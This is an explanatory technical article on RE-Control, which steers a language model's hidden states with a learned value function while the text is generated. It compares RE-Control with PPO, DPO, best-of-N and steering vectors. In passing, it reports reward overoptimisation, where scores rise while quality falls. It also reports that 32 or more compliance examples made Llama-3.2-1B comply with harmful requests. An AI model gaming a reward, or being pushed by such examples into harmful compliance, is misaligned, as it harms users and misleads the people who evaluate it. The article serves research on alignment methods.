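# Steering a language model's hidden states with a learned value function at decoding time

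## What steering at decoding time means

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, a process called decoding. Steering at decoding time means intervening in this process to make the finished answer more helpful, for example, or less harmful, without changing the network's weights. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called RE-Control in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*. It adds a small vector to the model's internal state before each new piece of text. The vector comes from a second, much smaller network that predicts how good the finished answer will be, and whose gradient gives the direction in which that prediction rises.

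### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Most modern language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. They generate text autoregressively, meaning that the model produces a token, appends it to the text so far, and uses the extended text to produce the next one. Generation stops when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token.

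Each layer turns the newest token's vector into another vector, drawing on the earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. For every token, each layer computes a "key" and a "value". Attention compares the newest token with the keys of the earlier ones to set a weight for each, then mixes their values in those proportions. (These values are unrelated to the value functions discussed below.) The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. This store, the key-value cache $h_t$, is how earlier tokens influence later ones.

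At the top of the stack the last layer leaves one vector for the newest position, the pre-logit state $o_t$. A final linear map, the language-model head $W$, converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y_t = i) = \frac{\exp\big((W o_t)_i\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((W o_t)_j\big)}$$

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the middle score to 2 changes them to 47%, 47% and 6%. Every score depends on $o_t$, so shifting $o_t$ can change the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The program samples a token $y_t$ from these probabilities and feeds it back into the model, which extends the cache and yields $o_{t+1}$. Most papers call the scores $W o_t$ "logits", but Kong and colleagues use that word for $o_t$ itself.

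A single token can change the rest of an answer. Kong and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Hacking a bank account". If the next token is "requires", the text continues with instructions, whereas after "is" the sentence can end with "illegal and unethical".

### Reward models and the pull of the base model

Training on internet text teaches a model to predict internet text, and a good prediction is often a poor answer. To push a model toward good answers, one first needs a number that measures them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, obtained theirs from people. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A reward model, itself a language model whose output layer gives a single number, then learned to reproduce the rankings. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer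 $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Under this rule (the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons) a gap of one point in reward stands for a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two points for 88%. Only gaps count. One can add a constant to every reward without changing anything, so a negative average reward is no bad sign in itself.

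A reward model's score is a respectable but far from perfect measure of quality. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the goal is simple enough, a rule can replace the reward model. Kong and colleagues give the example of a reward of 1 for a summary shorter than ten words and 0 otherwise.

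Maximising the reward alone would be a mistake. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best strategy would then put all probability on the single highest-scoring text. This holds even for a flawless reward, and in practice it makes the writing repetitive and less fluent. An imperfect reward also leads to reward overoptimisation, where the score keeps climbing while real quality falls. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which human raters saw quality improve at first and then deteriorate as training moved the model further from its starting point.

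The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base model, the model as it was before any steering. The measure of distance is the KL divergence. It averages, over the answers that the new distribution $\pi$ produces, the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under $\pi$ than under the base distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

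It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The KL-regularised objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

with $\lambda$ (many papers write $\beta$) as the price of distance. It has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Expanding the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into $-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \lambda\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is maximized exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

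The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $\exp(\text{reward}/\lambda)$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the base model gives a bad answer (reward 0) with probability 90% and a good one (reward 1) with probability 10%. The good answer's probability rises to 23% at $\lambda = 1$, 45% at $\lambda = 0.5$, and 94% at $\lambda = 0.2$. An answer that the base model would never give stays at zero probability whatever its reward.

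The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{450}$ possible answers of a hundred tokens, so nobody computes $\pi^*$ directly. Korbak and colleagues therefore separate the choice of target distribution from the choice of algorithm that approximates it. Fine-tuning stores an approximation in the weights, while decoding-time methods keep the weights fixed and change how the model generates text.

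### Other routes to a better answer

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the model's weights. The model samples answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the better-than-expected ones more probable. The clipping rule in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes the benefit of moving a probability too far in one step. For language models, Ouyang and colleagues add the KL term, a penalty at every token for departing from the starting model. Training happens before deployment and takes a lot of computation, because it involves several networks and constant sampling. Generating an answer afterwards takes no more computation than it did before training.

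Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, turns the formula for $\pi^*$ around to express the reward as $\lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}}) + \lambda \log Z$. Human preferences depend only on the gap between two rewards, so the awkward $Z$ cancels, and what remains is an ordinary classification loss on pairs of answers:

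$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Like PPO, DPO changes the model's weights, so the extra computation happens before deployment. DPO is much simpler to run, although Kong and colleagues object that it still requires managing two copies of the model. Both methods require retraining if someone later wants a different reward.

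Prompting changes only the input. The user or developer adds an instruction to be helpful and harmless, perhaps with a few examples, and the model has to process the extra tokens. How well this works depends heavily on how well the base model already follows instructions.

Best-of-N changes nothing inside the model either. It samples N complete answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so each question requires N generations and N scorings, and the user sees nothing until all of them have finished. The resulting distribution stays close to the base model's. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that its KL divergence from the base model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, about 1.8 for 16 samples. Earlier papers had treated this bound as the exact value, but the true divergence can be much smaller.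 With only two possible answers, equally likely, it never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the bound grows without limit as N increases. The paper also cites several comparisons in which best-of-N gave a better trade-off between divergence and win rate than reinforcement learning did, which makes it a strong baseline for more elaborate methods.

Controlled decoding steers a single answer while the model is writing it. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a "prefix scorer", a network that predicts the reward of a finished answer from a partly written one. At each step, the method scores candidate tokens and makes those with higher predicted rewards more likely, without editing the hidden states. The scorer has to be trained in advance, and running it slows the generation of every token. In a coarser variant, the base model drafts several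 short blocks of text and the scorer picks one. This variant reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples.

Static steering vectors edit the hidden states. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", record the activations at one layer, and subtract one set from the other. They then scale the difference and add it while the model processes a new prompt. The method needs only two passes through the model to prepare the vector and little more than an addition to apply it. A "weddings" vector raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from roughly 2% to more than 90%. Turner and colleagues add their vector at selected positions, while other versions add the same vector at every token. In both cases the vector does not adapt to the context,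 and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a vector that works on some inputs can have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others.

### The worth of an unfinished answer

A reward model scores finished answers, but steering mid-sentence requires predicting how good the answer is likely to become. A value function does this by estimating the expected final reward from the current state, averaged over the possible continuations.

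Suppose someone is driving to catch a train. The value of any point on the road is the chance of catching the train from there. A traffic light ahead is green 60% of the time. Drivers who get a green light catch the train in 90% of cases, and those who get a red one in 40%. The chance just before the light is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. On the platform, the driver has either caught the train or missed it, so the chance is 100% or 0%. The Bellman equation is the general rule that the value of a state equals the expected value of the next state, or the reward itself if the process ends there. It is useful for learning because a learner can correct an estimate using the estimate one step later, without waiting for the end of the journey.

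For a language model, the points on the road correspond to partial answers, the traffic light to the random draw of the next token, and the platform to the end-of-sequence token. Mudgal and colleagues define the value $V$ of a partial answer as the expected reward if the base model writes the rest without steering. Their prefix scorer is a learned approximation of $V$. In the notation above, they sample each token $z$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(z)\exp(V(z)/\lambda)$, where $V(z)$ is the value after adding $z$. The formula has the same form as $\pi^*$, with a token in place of the answer and a predicted reward in place of the actual one. However, it solves a token-by-token version of the objective, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the version for whole answers.

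### RE-Control

RE-Control steers with the slope of a value function of this kind. A network of two or three layers predicts the final reward from the model's hidden state, and before each token the method moves that state a short way in the direction that raises the prediction. Kong and colleagues treat text generation as a dynamical system, so they borrow a term from control theory and call the displacement the control input, $u_t$. The push can change from token to token because the network's slope depends on the state. Their static baseline predicts reward with a linear regression, whose slope is the same everywhere, so its push never varies. RE-Control's objective penalises the squared length of $u_t$ where the standard one penalises KL divergence, and nothing guarantees that the steered model samples from $\pi^*$. PPLM, the Plug and Play Language Model of Dathathri and colleagues, edited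 activations by gradient earlier. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes how it updates the key-value pairs with gradients from a classifier, mostly to control single attributes such as topic or sentiment. Lingkai Kong, Haorui Wang and Wenhao Mu, who share first authorship, and seven co-authors from Georgia Tech, Cornell, Berkeley and Trento released the RE-Control preprint in June 2024 and published the paper the same year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

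## The language model as a system with a control input

Control theory studies how to steer something that changes over time, such as an aircraft or a robot arm, by acting on it again and again. The state $s_t$ holds everything about the present that matters for what happens next. At each step the controller picks an input $u_t$, chance adds a disturbance $\omega_t$, and a fixed rule $f$ turns all three into the next state:

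$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t, \omega_t)$$

For an aircraft, the state includes position and speed, the input is the setting of the rudder and engines, and the disturbance is the wind. A policy is a rule that picks the input from the current state, and optimal control is the search for the policy with the largest expected total reward. Applying this to a language model requires deciding what its state is, where randomness enters, and where an input could be added.

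### Text generation as a dynamical system

Kong and colleagues take the key-value cache and the pre-logit state together as the state, $s_t = \{h_t, o_t\}$. Without any control, generation follows

$$y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W o_t), \qquad (h_{t+1},\, o_{t+1}) = f_{\text{LM}}(h_t, y_t)$$

The function $f_{\text{LM}}$ is one pass through the frozen transformer. The prompt sets the initial state $s_0$. The process stops when the model samples the end-of-sequence token or, in the experiments, after 128 tokens. The sampled token acts as the disturbance, since the state and the token together determine the next state.

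The analogy is slightly inexact because wind does not usually depend on the state of the aircraft, whereas the token probabilities depend on $o_t$. We can remove this dependence by letting $\omega_t$ be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each token gets a segment of that interval with length equal to its probability, and the model outputs the token whose segment contains $\omega_t$. The text has the same probabilities as before, but the noise no longer depends on the state, which makes it easier to trace the effect of an edit.

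Other papers treat the text itself as the state. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) uses a sliding window of the most recent tokens, while *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses the whole sequence, which grows by a token at each step. For the base model, using the text instead of the cache and the pre-logit state makes no difference, because both can be recomputed from the text. The choice matters once someone edits the cache, since two copies of the model can then continue identical text differently.

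### Two places to push

The base model has no input of this kind, so Kong and colleagues add one to each half of the state:

$$\tilde o_t = o_t + u_t^{o}, \qquad \tilde h_t = h_t + u_t^{h}$$

The vector $u_t^{o}$ shifts the pre-logit state, and $u_t^{h}$ shifts the stored keys and values. Generation then continues from the edited halves:

$$y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W \tilde o_t), \qquad (h_{t+1},\, o_{t+1}) = f_{\text{LM}}(\tilde h_t,\, y_t)$$

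The right-hand equation does not contain $\tilde o_t$ because the transformer receives only the cache and the new token, not the edited pre-logit state. An edit to $o_t$ can therefore influence the rest of the answer only by changing which token the model outputs.

In a toy model, the vocabulary has three tokens and the pre-logit state has two dimensions. The rows of the head are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). If $o_t = (1, 0)$, the scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding $u_t^{o} = (-0.5, 1)$ moves the state to (0.5, 1) and changes the scores to 0.5, 1 and −1.5. The probabilities become about 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049, so B replaces A as the most likely token.

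The random number $\omega_t$ determines which token the model outputs. Without the edit, the model outputs A if $\omega_t$ is below 0.665, B if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and C if it is higher. With the edit, the cutoffs are 0.359 and 0.951. If $\omega_t$ is 0.2, the model outputs A either way and the edit has no effect on anything that follows. If $\omega_t$ is 0.5, the model outputs B instead of A, B's keys and values enter the cache, and the whole continuation may change. The edit changes the token in about 35% of draws. A single edit therefore usually leaves the token unchanged, but RE-Control makes an edit at every token. If the same odds held for ten tokens in a row, the chance that none of the ten edits changed a token would be a little over 1%.

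Steering through $o_t$ alone can therefore produce only texts that the base model could also have sampled. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability with or without the edit, and after each draw the cache is exactly what the base model would have computed for the same text.

An edit to the cache takes effect later than an edit to $o_t$ but lasts longer. The input $u_t^{h}$ cannot affect the token $y_t$, only the ones after it. But the altered keys and values stay in the cache and every later token attends to them, so the new entries that the model computes shift as well. In effect, the model continues from a past that may not correspond to any text. Static steering vectors do something similar when they act on a middle layer, because the layers above it compute shifted keys and values from their shifted inputs, and these go into the cache. The vectors of Turner and colleagues therefore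 persist in a way that an edit to $o_t$ does not.

The cache is also far larger than $o_t$. In Vicuna-7B, one of the models that Kong and colleagues steer, $o_t$ has 4,096 numbers, while the cache grows by about 262,000 numbers with every token. In the RE-Control experiments, they edit only $o_t$. They expect that editing the cache too would improve the results, but leave that to future work.

### What the controller tries to maximise

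The objective subtracts a charge for control effort from the expected reward:

$$\max_{u_1,\dots,u_T}\;\; \mathbb{E}[R] \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|u_t\|_2^2$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the finished answer. An unfinished answer gets no reward, so the reward doesn't directly show which tokens were responsible for it. The coefficient $\lambda$ again sets the penalty for straying from the base model, measured here by squared length instead of KL divergence.

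In the toy model, suppose the answer is a single token, with a reward of 1 for B and 0 for the others. The edit raises the expected reward from 0.245 to 0.592, a gain of about 0.35. The edit's squared length is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the gain exceeds the penalty of $1.25\lambda$ only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.28. RE-Control keeps its inputs small by taking a limited number of small gradient steps instead of solving for the best input exactly.

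Squared length is a crude measure of how much an input changes the text. The toy edit produces a KL divergence of about 0.27 between the new and old token distributions. An input of the same length along (1, 0), which makes the most likely token even more likely, produces only 0.13. An input that raised every token's score equally would leave the token probabilities unchanged but still incur the squared-length penalty. For this reason, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, weight each direction by its effect on the token probabilities.

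### The distributions that an edit to the pre-logit state can reach

Entesari and colleagues point out that even well-chosen inputs cannot in general reproduce $\pi^*$, the ideal solution of the KL-regularised objective, because pre-logit steering produces only a restricted family of distributions.

To see why, work out what $\pi^*$ requires at a single step. Given the text so far, $y_{<t}$, its probability for the next token $i$ is proportional to

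$$\pi_{\text{base}}(i \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\,r/\lambda} \,\big|\, x, y_{<t}, i\,\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the ways in which the base model might finish the answer after token $i$. The control input must therefore raise each token's score by the logarithm of that expectation. Call the list of required increases $\delta$. The softmax ignores any constant $c$ added to all the scores, so the input needs to satisfy

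$$W u_t^{o} = \delta + c\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. For Vicuna-7B this amounts to 32,000 equations, one for each token in the vocabulary, with 4,097 unknowns: the entries of $u_t^{o}$ and the constant. Unless $\delta$ happens to have a very special form, there is no solution.

The toy model is too small to have this problem. Its two dimensions are enough to set the ratios between three probabilities, so a suitable control input can produce any distribution that gives every token a positive probability. Adding a fourth token D with the row (0, 0) introduces the problem. D's score is always 0, and the scores of the other three always sum to 0, so the probability of D is the geometric mean of the others, $p_D = (p_A\, p_B\, p_C)^{1/3}$. It can never exceed 25%, which it reaches only when all four tokens are equally likely. At $o_t = (1, 0)$ it is about 20%. If D earns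 a reward of 1 and the other tokens earn nothing, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ the ideal distribution gives D a probability of 64%, which no control input can produce.

A real head has thousands of dimensions, so it constrains the controller much less than this one does. The argument shows a gap between the ideal distribution and the reachable ones, but not how much the gap reduces the reward.

Entesari and colleagues accept a further restriction in their method, which optimises one vector for each position in the answer. The twelfth token therefore gets the same vector whatever the first eleven tokens are. RE-Control does not have this restriction, because its input depends on the state, but it still has the limit that comes from the head.

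### Which outputs a prompt can reach

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews three ways to apply a control input to a model: prompts, edits to its parameters and edits to its activations. Most of the theory about what control can achieve concerns prompts. An output is reachable from a given starting state if some input leads to it, and a system is controllable if every target is reachable from every starting state.

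Soatto and colleagues argue that a well-trained chatbot is controllable. Sufficiently random sampling can produce any string with some minuscule probability, so controllability would be trivial if it only required that a string be possible. They therefore require that a sentence be reachable almost certainly, and they consider only meaningful sentences. They call a sentence meaningful if it can be assembled from segments of text found on the Internet, whether or not it is true or sensible. A model counts as well-trained if every sentence it produces with more than some threshold probability is meaningful.

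The conclusion depends on a postulate that comes close to assuming the result. Soatto and colleagues group sentences with the same meaning and assume that the model's map from one meaning to the next is effectively a bijection, so that exactly one meaning leads to each meaning. Their theorems show this dependence. A user can control the last few tokens of the context only if the model's next-token function can produce every token. That condition is not sufficient, and the sufficient condition is much stronger. With the rest of the context held fixed, changing the token at one particular position must be enough to produce any next token, and each choice must produce a different one.

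That is a demanding requirement for a model whose context runs to thousands of tokens. Soatto and colleagues present no experiments to support the argument because, they say, anyone can refute a faulty deduction by deduction. That is a fair reason not to test the deduction, but the premises are claims about real models, and they acknowledge that these need experimental tests. Their own tests concern how models represent meaning. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also describes the result as a proof under strong assumptions.

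Bhargava and colleagues drop the restriction to meaningful sentences and search for prompts directly. They take a passage from Wikipedia and a target token, then look for up to ten tokens that make the target the model's most likely next token when placed before the passage. They call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a set of such pairs if prompts of at most $k$ tokens work for at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the pairs. They tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B.

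On 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, the search found a prompt that made the actual next token the model's most likely prediction more than 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens that the model initially ranked most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When the targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7B fell to 46%. Some of the least likely tokens still became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer, so a token can be reachable even if its initial probability is low. These success rates are lower bounds, since a search can miss a prompt that exists. The results make it doubtful that changing one token is always enough, but they do not disprove it.

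Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single attention layer. The output of such a layer at each position mixes contributions from the prompt and from the fixed text. Pick a desired output, and let $Y_\perp^{i}$ be the part of the fixed text's own output at position $i$ that lies at right angles to it. The prompt has to cancel this part, and a short prompt can contribute only so much. No prompt of $k$ tokens reaches the target if, at any position,

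$$\|Y_\perp^{i}\| > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u$$

Here $M_u$ is the greatest length of a prompt token's vector, and $\sigma_v$ is the largest factor by which the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector. The number $g_i$ is the total unnormalised attention from position $i$ to the fixed text, and $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the attention score between text and prompt. The right-hand side grows in proportion to $k$, so the theorem rules out fewer targets for longer prompts. A target that the theorem does not rule out may still be unreachable.

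These experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely token, and a target of one token. They do not show that a prompt can make the model produce a chosen answer of a hundred tokens. The prompts also come from an optimiser and may not make sense to a person.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ordinary requests can control a model's output. In one task, a user asks for a story with a formality score between 0 and 1, then says whether the result was too formal or too informal, for up to five turns. A score counts as controllable if the model gets within 0.1 of it from at least 90% of opening contexts. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models tested (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) covered the full range. With five examples, Qwen and Gemma covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM did not. The feedback often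 made the models overshoot, even though it stated both the requested score and the one just produced.

Cheng and colleagues treat the model as a black box and estimate the reachable set by sampling. If there are ten possible outcomes and a random prompt triggers each at least 5% of the time, it takes 104 samples to be 95% sure of seeing all ten. The guarantee holds only for the distribution the prompts are sampled from. A prompt that nobody would think to write may still produce an outcome that is "unreachable" in this sense, so the fragile control that Cheng and colleagues find is compatible with the high success rates of Bhargava and colleagues.

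### How hidden-state control differs from prompting

A prompt is usually open-loop control, because the user fixes the input before the answer begins. RE-Control is closed-loop, because each input depends on the model's current state. Prompts are also discrete, while a control input on a hidden state can be any vector of real numbers.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this difference formally in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. The model maps each prompt to particular points in the space of activations. Steering adds a vector, and the result has zero probability of falling exactly on a point that belongs to another prompt. They prove this for random vectors and for the common kind computed by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on another. Someone could construct a vector that forces a match at one token, but the match would almost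 surely fail at the next.

In tests on three models with up to about a billion parameters, an algorithm that recovers prompts from ordinary activations always failed at the first token when given steered activations. Mishra and colleagues consider only exact equality, so they do not rule out a prompt whose activations come close, and their proof does not cover models that store activations at reduced precision. Different activations can still produce similar behaviour. When the researchers put 32 or more examples of compliance before a harmful request, Llama-3.2-1B began to comply, as it did under steering, although its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

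The theorem does not directly cover RE-Control, because it concerns a fixed vector added at every position and RE-Control's input changes from token to token. The counting argument makes it plausible that $o_t + u_t^{o}$ also matches no prompt, but the effect is limited because only the language-model head uses that vector, and the cache is still one that a real text produces. An edit to the cache, or to a middle layer, would put the model in states that no prompt produces and keep it there.

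Access to more states does not guarantee better control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared prompts with steering vectors on personality, sentiment and language features, and prompting did better overall. Steering vectors matched or beat prompting only for the most coarsely specified behaviour, and they fell further behind as the specification became finer. However, these vectors were prepared in advance and, unlike RE-Control, did not use feedback from the state.

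## Training a value function on hidden states

RE-Control needs a trained value function before it can steer a model. Kong and colleagues train a separate one for each combination of base model and reward.

### Collecting the data

Kong and colleagues use two datasets. HH-RLHF is a public collection of about 161,000 training examples on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each example pairs a prompt with two answers, one of which a person preferred. RE-Control uses only the prompts at this stage, because the base model writes its own answers. The procedure allows $M$ answers per prompt, but Kong and colleagues sample one. A reward model built on LLaMA-7B and trained on HH-RLHF then scores each answer. The other dataset, Stanford SHP, is a collection of Reddit questions with 349,000 training examples. For its prompts, a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, scores the base model's answers.

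The researchers extract the state $s_t$ at every token of each answer. In practice they need only the pre-logit state $o_t$, because their network reads nothing else. A 100-token answer gives 100 training states but only one reward. HH-RLHF yields up to 20 million states, which take considerable storage, and only about 160,000 rewards.

### The Bellman loss

At each state the base model may end the answer or go on. Let $p_t(i)$ be the probability of token $i$, and $s_{t+1}^{(i)}$ the state that follows it. The Bellman equation then reads

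$$V(s_t) = p_t(\text{end})\; r \;+ \sum_{i \neq \text{end}} p_t(i)\; V\big(s_{t+1}^{(i)}\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the answer if it stops here. If the model ends the answer 10% of the time, for a reward of 4, and otherwise reaches states worth 6 on average, the current state is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.8.

Kong and colleagues write the equation as two cases, one for the end token and one for all others. Taken literally, this makes the value of $s_t$ depend on a token that the model has not yet sampled from $s_t$. Mudgal and colleagues avoid this problem because their state is the text so far, including the newest token. The error does no harm in training, because the network is trained on both cases in the proportions in which they occur and learns the average.

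Nobody can compute the sum over all tokens cheaply, because every candidate token would need its own pass through the transformer. Kong and colleagues use the token that the model actually drew. The network $V_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_{\text{answers}} \sum_t \big(V_\phi(s_t) - \text{stop-grad}(\hat v_t)\big)^2, \qquad \hat v_t = \begin{cases} V_\phi(s_{t+1}) & \text{if } y_t \neq \text{end} \\ r & \text{if } y_t = \text{end} \end{cases}$$

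Training a network to match its own later estimate is called bootstrapping. The stop-gradient operator treats the target as a fixed number during training, even though it comes from the same network. Each update therefore moves the earlier prediction toward the later one, not the reverse.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, the last of them the end token, and receives a reward of 6. The network currently assigns values of 4, 5 and 5 to the three states. The targets are 5, 5 and 6, so the squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, and the loss is 2. If the three values were separate numbers and each moved all the way to its target, they would become 5, 5 and 6. A second pass would give 5, 6 and 6, and a third 6, 6 and 6. The reward changes the last state's value first, then affects one earlier state with each further pass.

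At that rate, the reward of a 128-token answer would need 128 passes to reach the first token, and Kong and colleagues train for only 100. A network spreads the information faster than separate numbers would, because its predictions share weights. In practice each update takes only a small step, but raising the prediction for one state also raises it for similar states, including ones much earlier in other answers.

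Without the stop-gradient, the first pass would also push the second value down from 5 toward the first state's 4, although the answer scored 6. The damage doesn't go away with more training. Consider a prefix whose continuations score 2 or 8 equally often, with the next token settling which. The average squared error for a prediction $V$ is

$$\tfrac12 (V-2)^2 + \tfrac12 (V-8)^2 = (V-5)^2 + 9$$

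so the best prediction is 5. The remaining 9 comes from the randomness of the text, and no network can remove it. Now look at the two states that can follow. Their rewards are certain, and with the stop-gradient their values settle at 2 and 8. Without it, the loss would also reward them for being close to the 5 that came before, and they would settle at 3.5 and 6.5.

*The LLM Already Knows* (2025) applies the same kind of loss to hidden states to estimate how difficult a question is for a model, but multiplies every target by a discount factor $\gamma$. RE-Control uses no discount ($\gamma = 1$), which is better for steering. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 6 a hundred tokens away would count as only 2.2, and a reward of −6 as −2.2. Steering would then favour short answers when rewards are positive and long ones when they are negative. The base model, Vicuna-7B, averages about 5.9 on HH-RLHF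 and −5.7 on SHP, so a discount would have biased the method in opposite directions on the two datasets. Without a discount, adding a constant to all rewards shifts every value equally and leaves the gradient unchanged.

### Answers that never reach the end token

In the loss above, the reward appears only when the model produces the end token. Kong and colleagues cap answers at 128 tokens, which cuts many of them off. Several of the sample outputs they print stop mid-sentence, and they instruct GPT-4, which judges the answers, not to penalise a cut-off ending. They do not say what target the last state of a cut-off answer receives during training.

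If the last permitted token counts as the end of an answer, the reward model scores unfinished text, and the value function learns to predict the score of an answer cut off at 128 tokens. That would at least match the evaluation, which uses the same cap, but the network would have to estimate from the hidden state how close the cutoff is.

Discarding the unfinished answers would be cleaner, but it would leave only short answers in the training set. Keeping them without a reward would have much the same effect, because the only targets for their states would be one another's predicted values, which any constant fits perfectly. These states would get sensible values only through their resemblance to states from shorter answers. In both cases, the value function would tend to predict how good an answer is if it finishes early, rather than the expected reward of whatever the model is about to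 write.

### Bootstrapping or the final reward

A simpler way to train the network is to use the final reward as the target for every state in an answer. In the three-token example, all three targets would be 6 from the start. Mudgal and colleagues call this version CD-FUDGE, after an earlier method, and compare it with a bootstrapped version, CD-Q.

The direct target is noisy but unbiased. For any state, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

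$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s) - R)^2 \mid s\big] = \big(V_\phi(s) - V(s)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)$$

The variance does not depend on the network, so minimising the left side also minimises the distance between the network's output and the true value. Mudgal and colleagues prove, under regularity assumptions, that stochastic gradient descent on this loss converges to a stationary point of the error against the true value function. The answers have to come from the base model, since otherwise the average reward would be for a different distribution of continuations.

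Bootstrapping reduces the noise. Suppose the token that decides between 2 and 8 in the earlier example comes ten tokens later. Direct regression still gives the first state a target of 2 or 8, but once the network has learned that the following state is worth 5, the bootstrapped target is 5. This matters more with one answer per prompt, because the data never contains two continuations of the same prefix to average. The network has to average over similar states from different prompts instead, and the bootstrapped target already reflects that average.

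These targets are biased, at least until training converges. In the three-token example, the first target was 5 when the answer scored 6, and an error at a late state spreads to all the earlier ones. The targets also change whenever the weights do, so training does not minimize a fixed loss, and with a nonlinear network it is not guaranteed to converge. Mudgal and colleagues mention a modified procedure that provably converges, and Kong and colleagues leave such algorithms to future work.

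The evidence on which target works better is mixed. Mudgal and colleagues first used answer length as the reward, so the results did not depend on the quality of a reward model. On finished test answers, the direct version's predictions were much noisier than the bootstrapped version's. When the two versions were used to choose between blocks of text, only the bootstrapped one matched best-of-N, and the researchers suspect that noise was the reason. On human preferences, the two performed almost equally. Over 1,500 test pairs from HH-RLHF, the direct version picked the preferred answer 62.9% of the time and the bootstrapped version 63.1%, a difference of about three pairs. A reward model of the same size picked it 70.9% of the time.

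Their bootstrapped target also has an advantage over RE-Control's because it averages the predicted value over all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This removes the noise from sampling the next token and allows training on text that the base model did not write. RE-Control's target uses only the one sampled token, so it keeps some of that noise and requires the base model's own answers.

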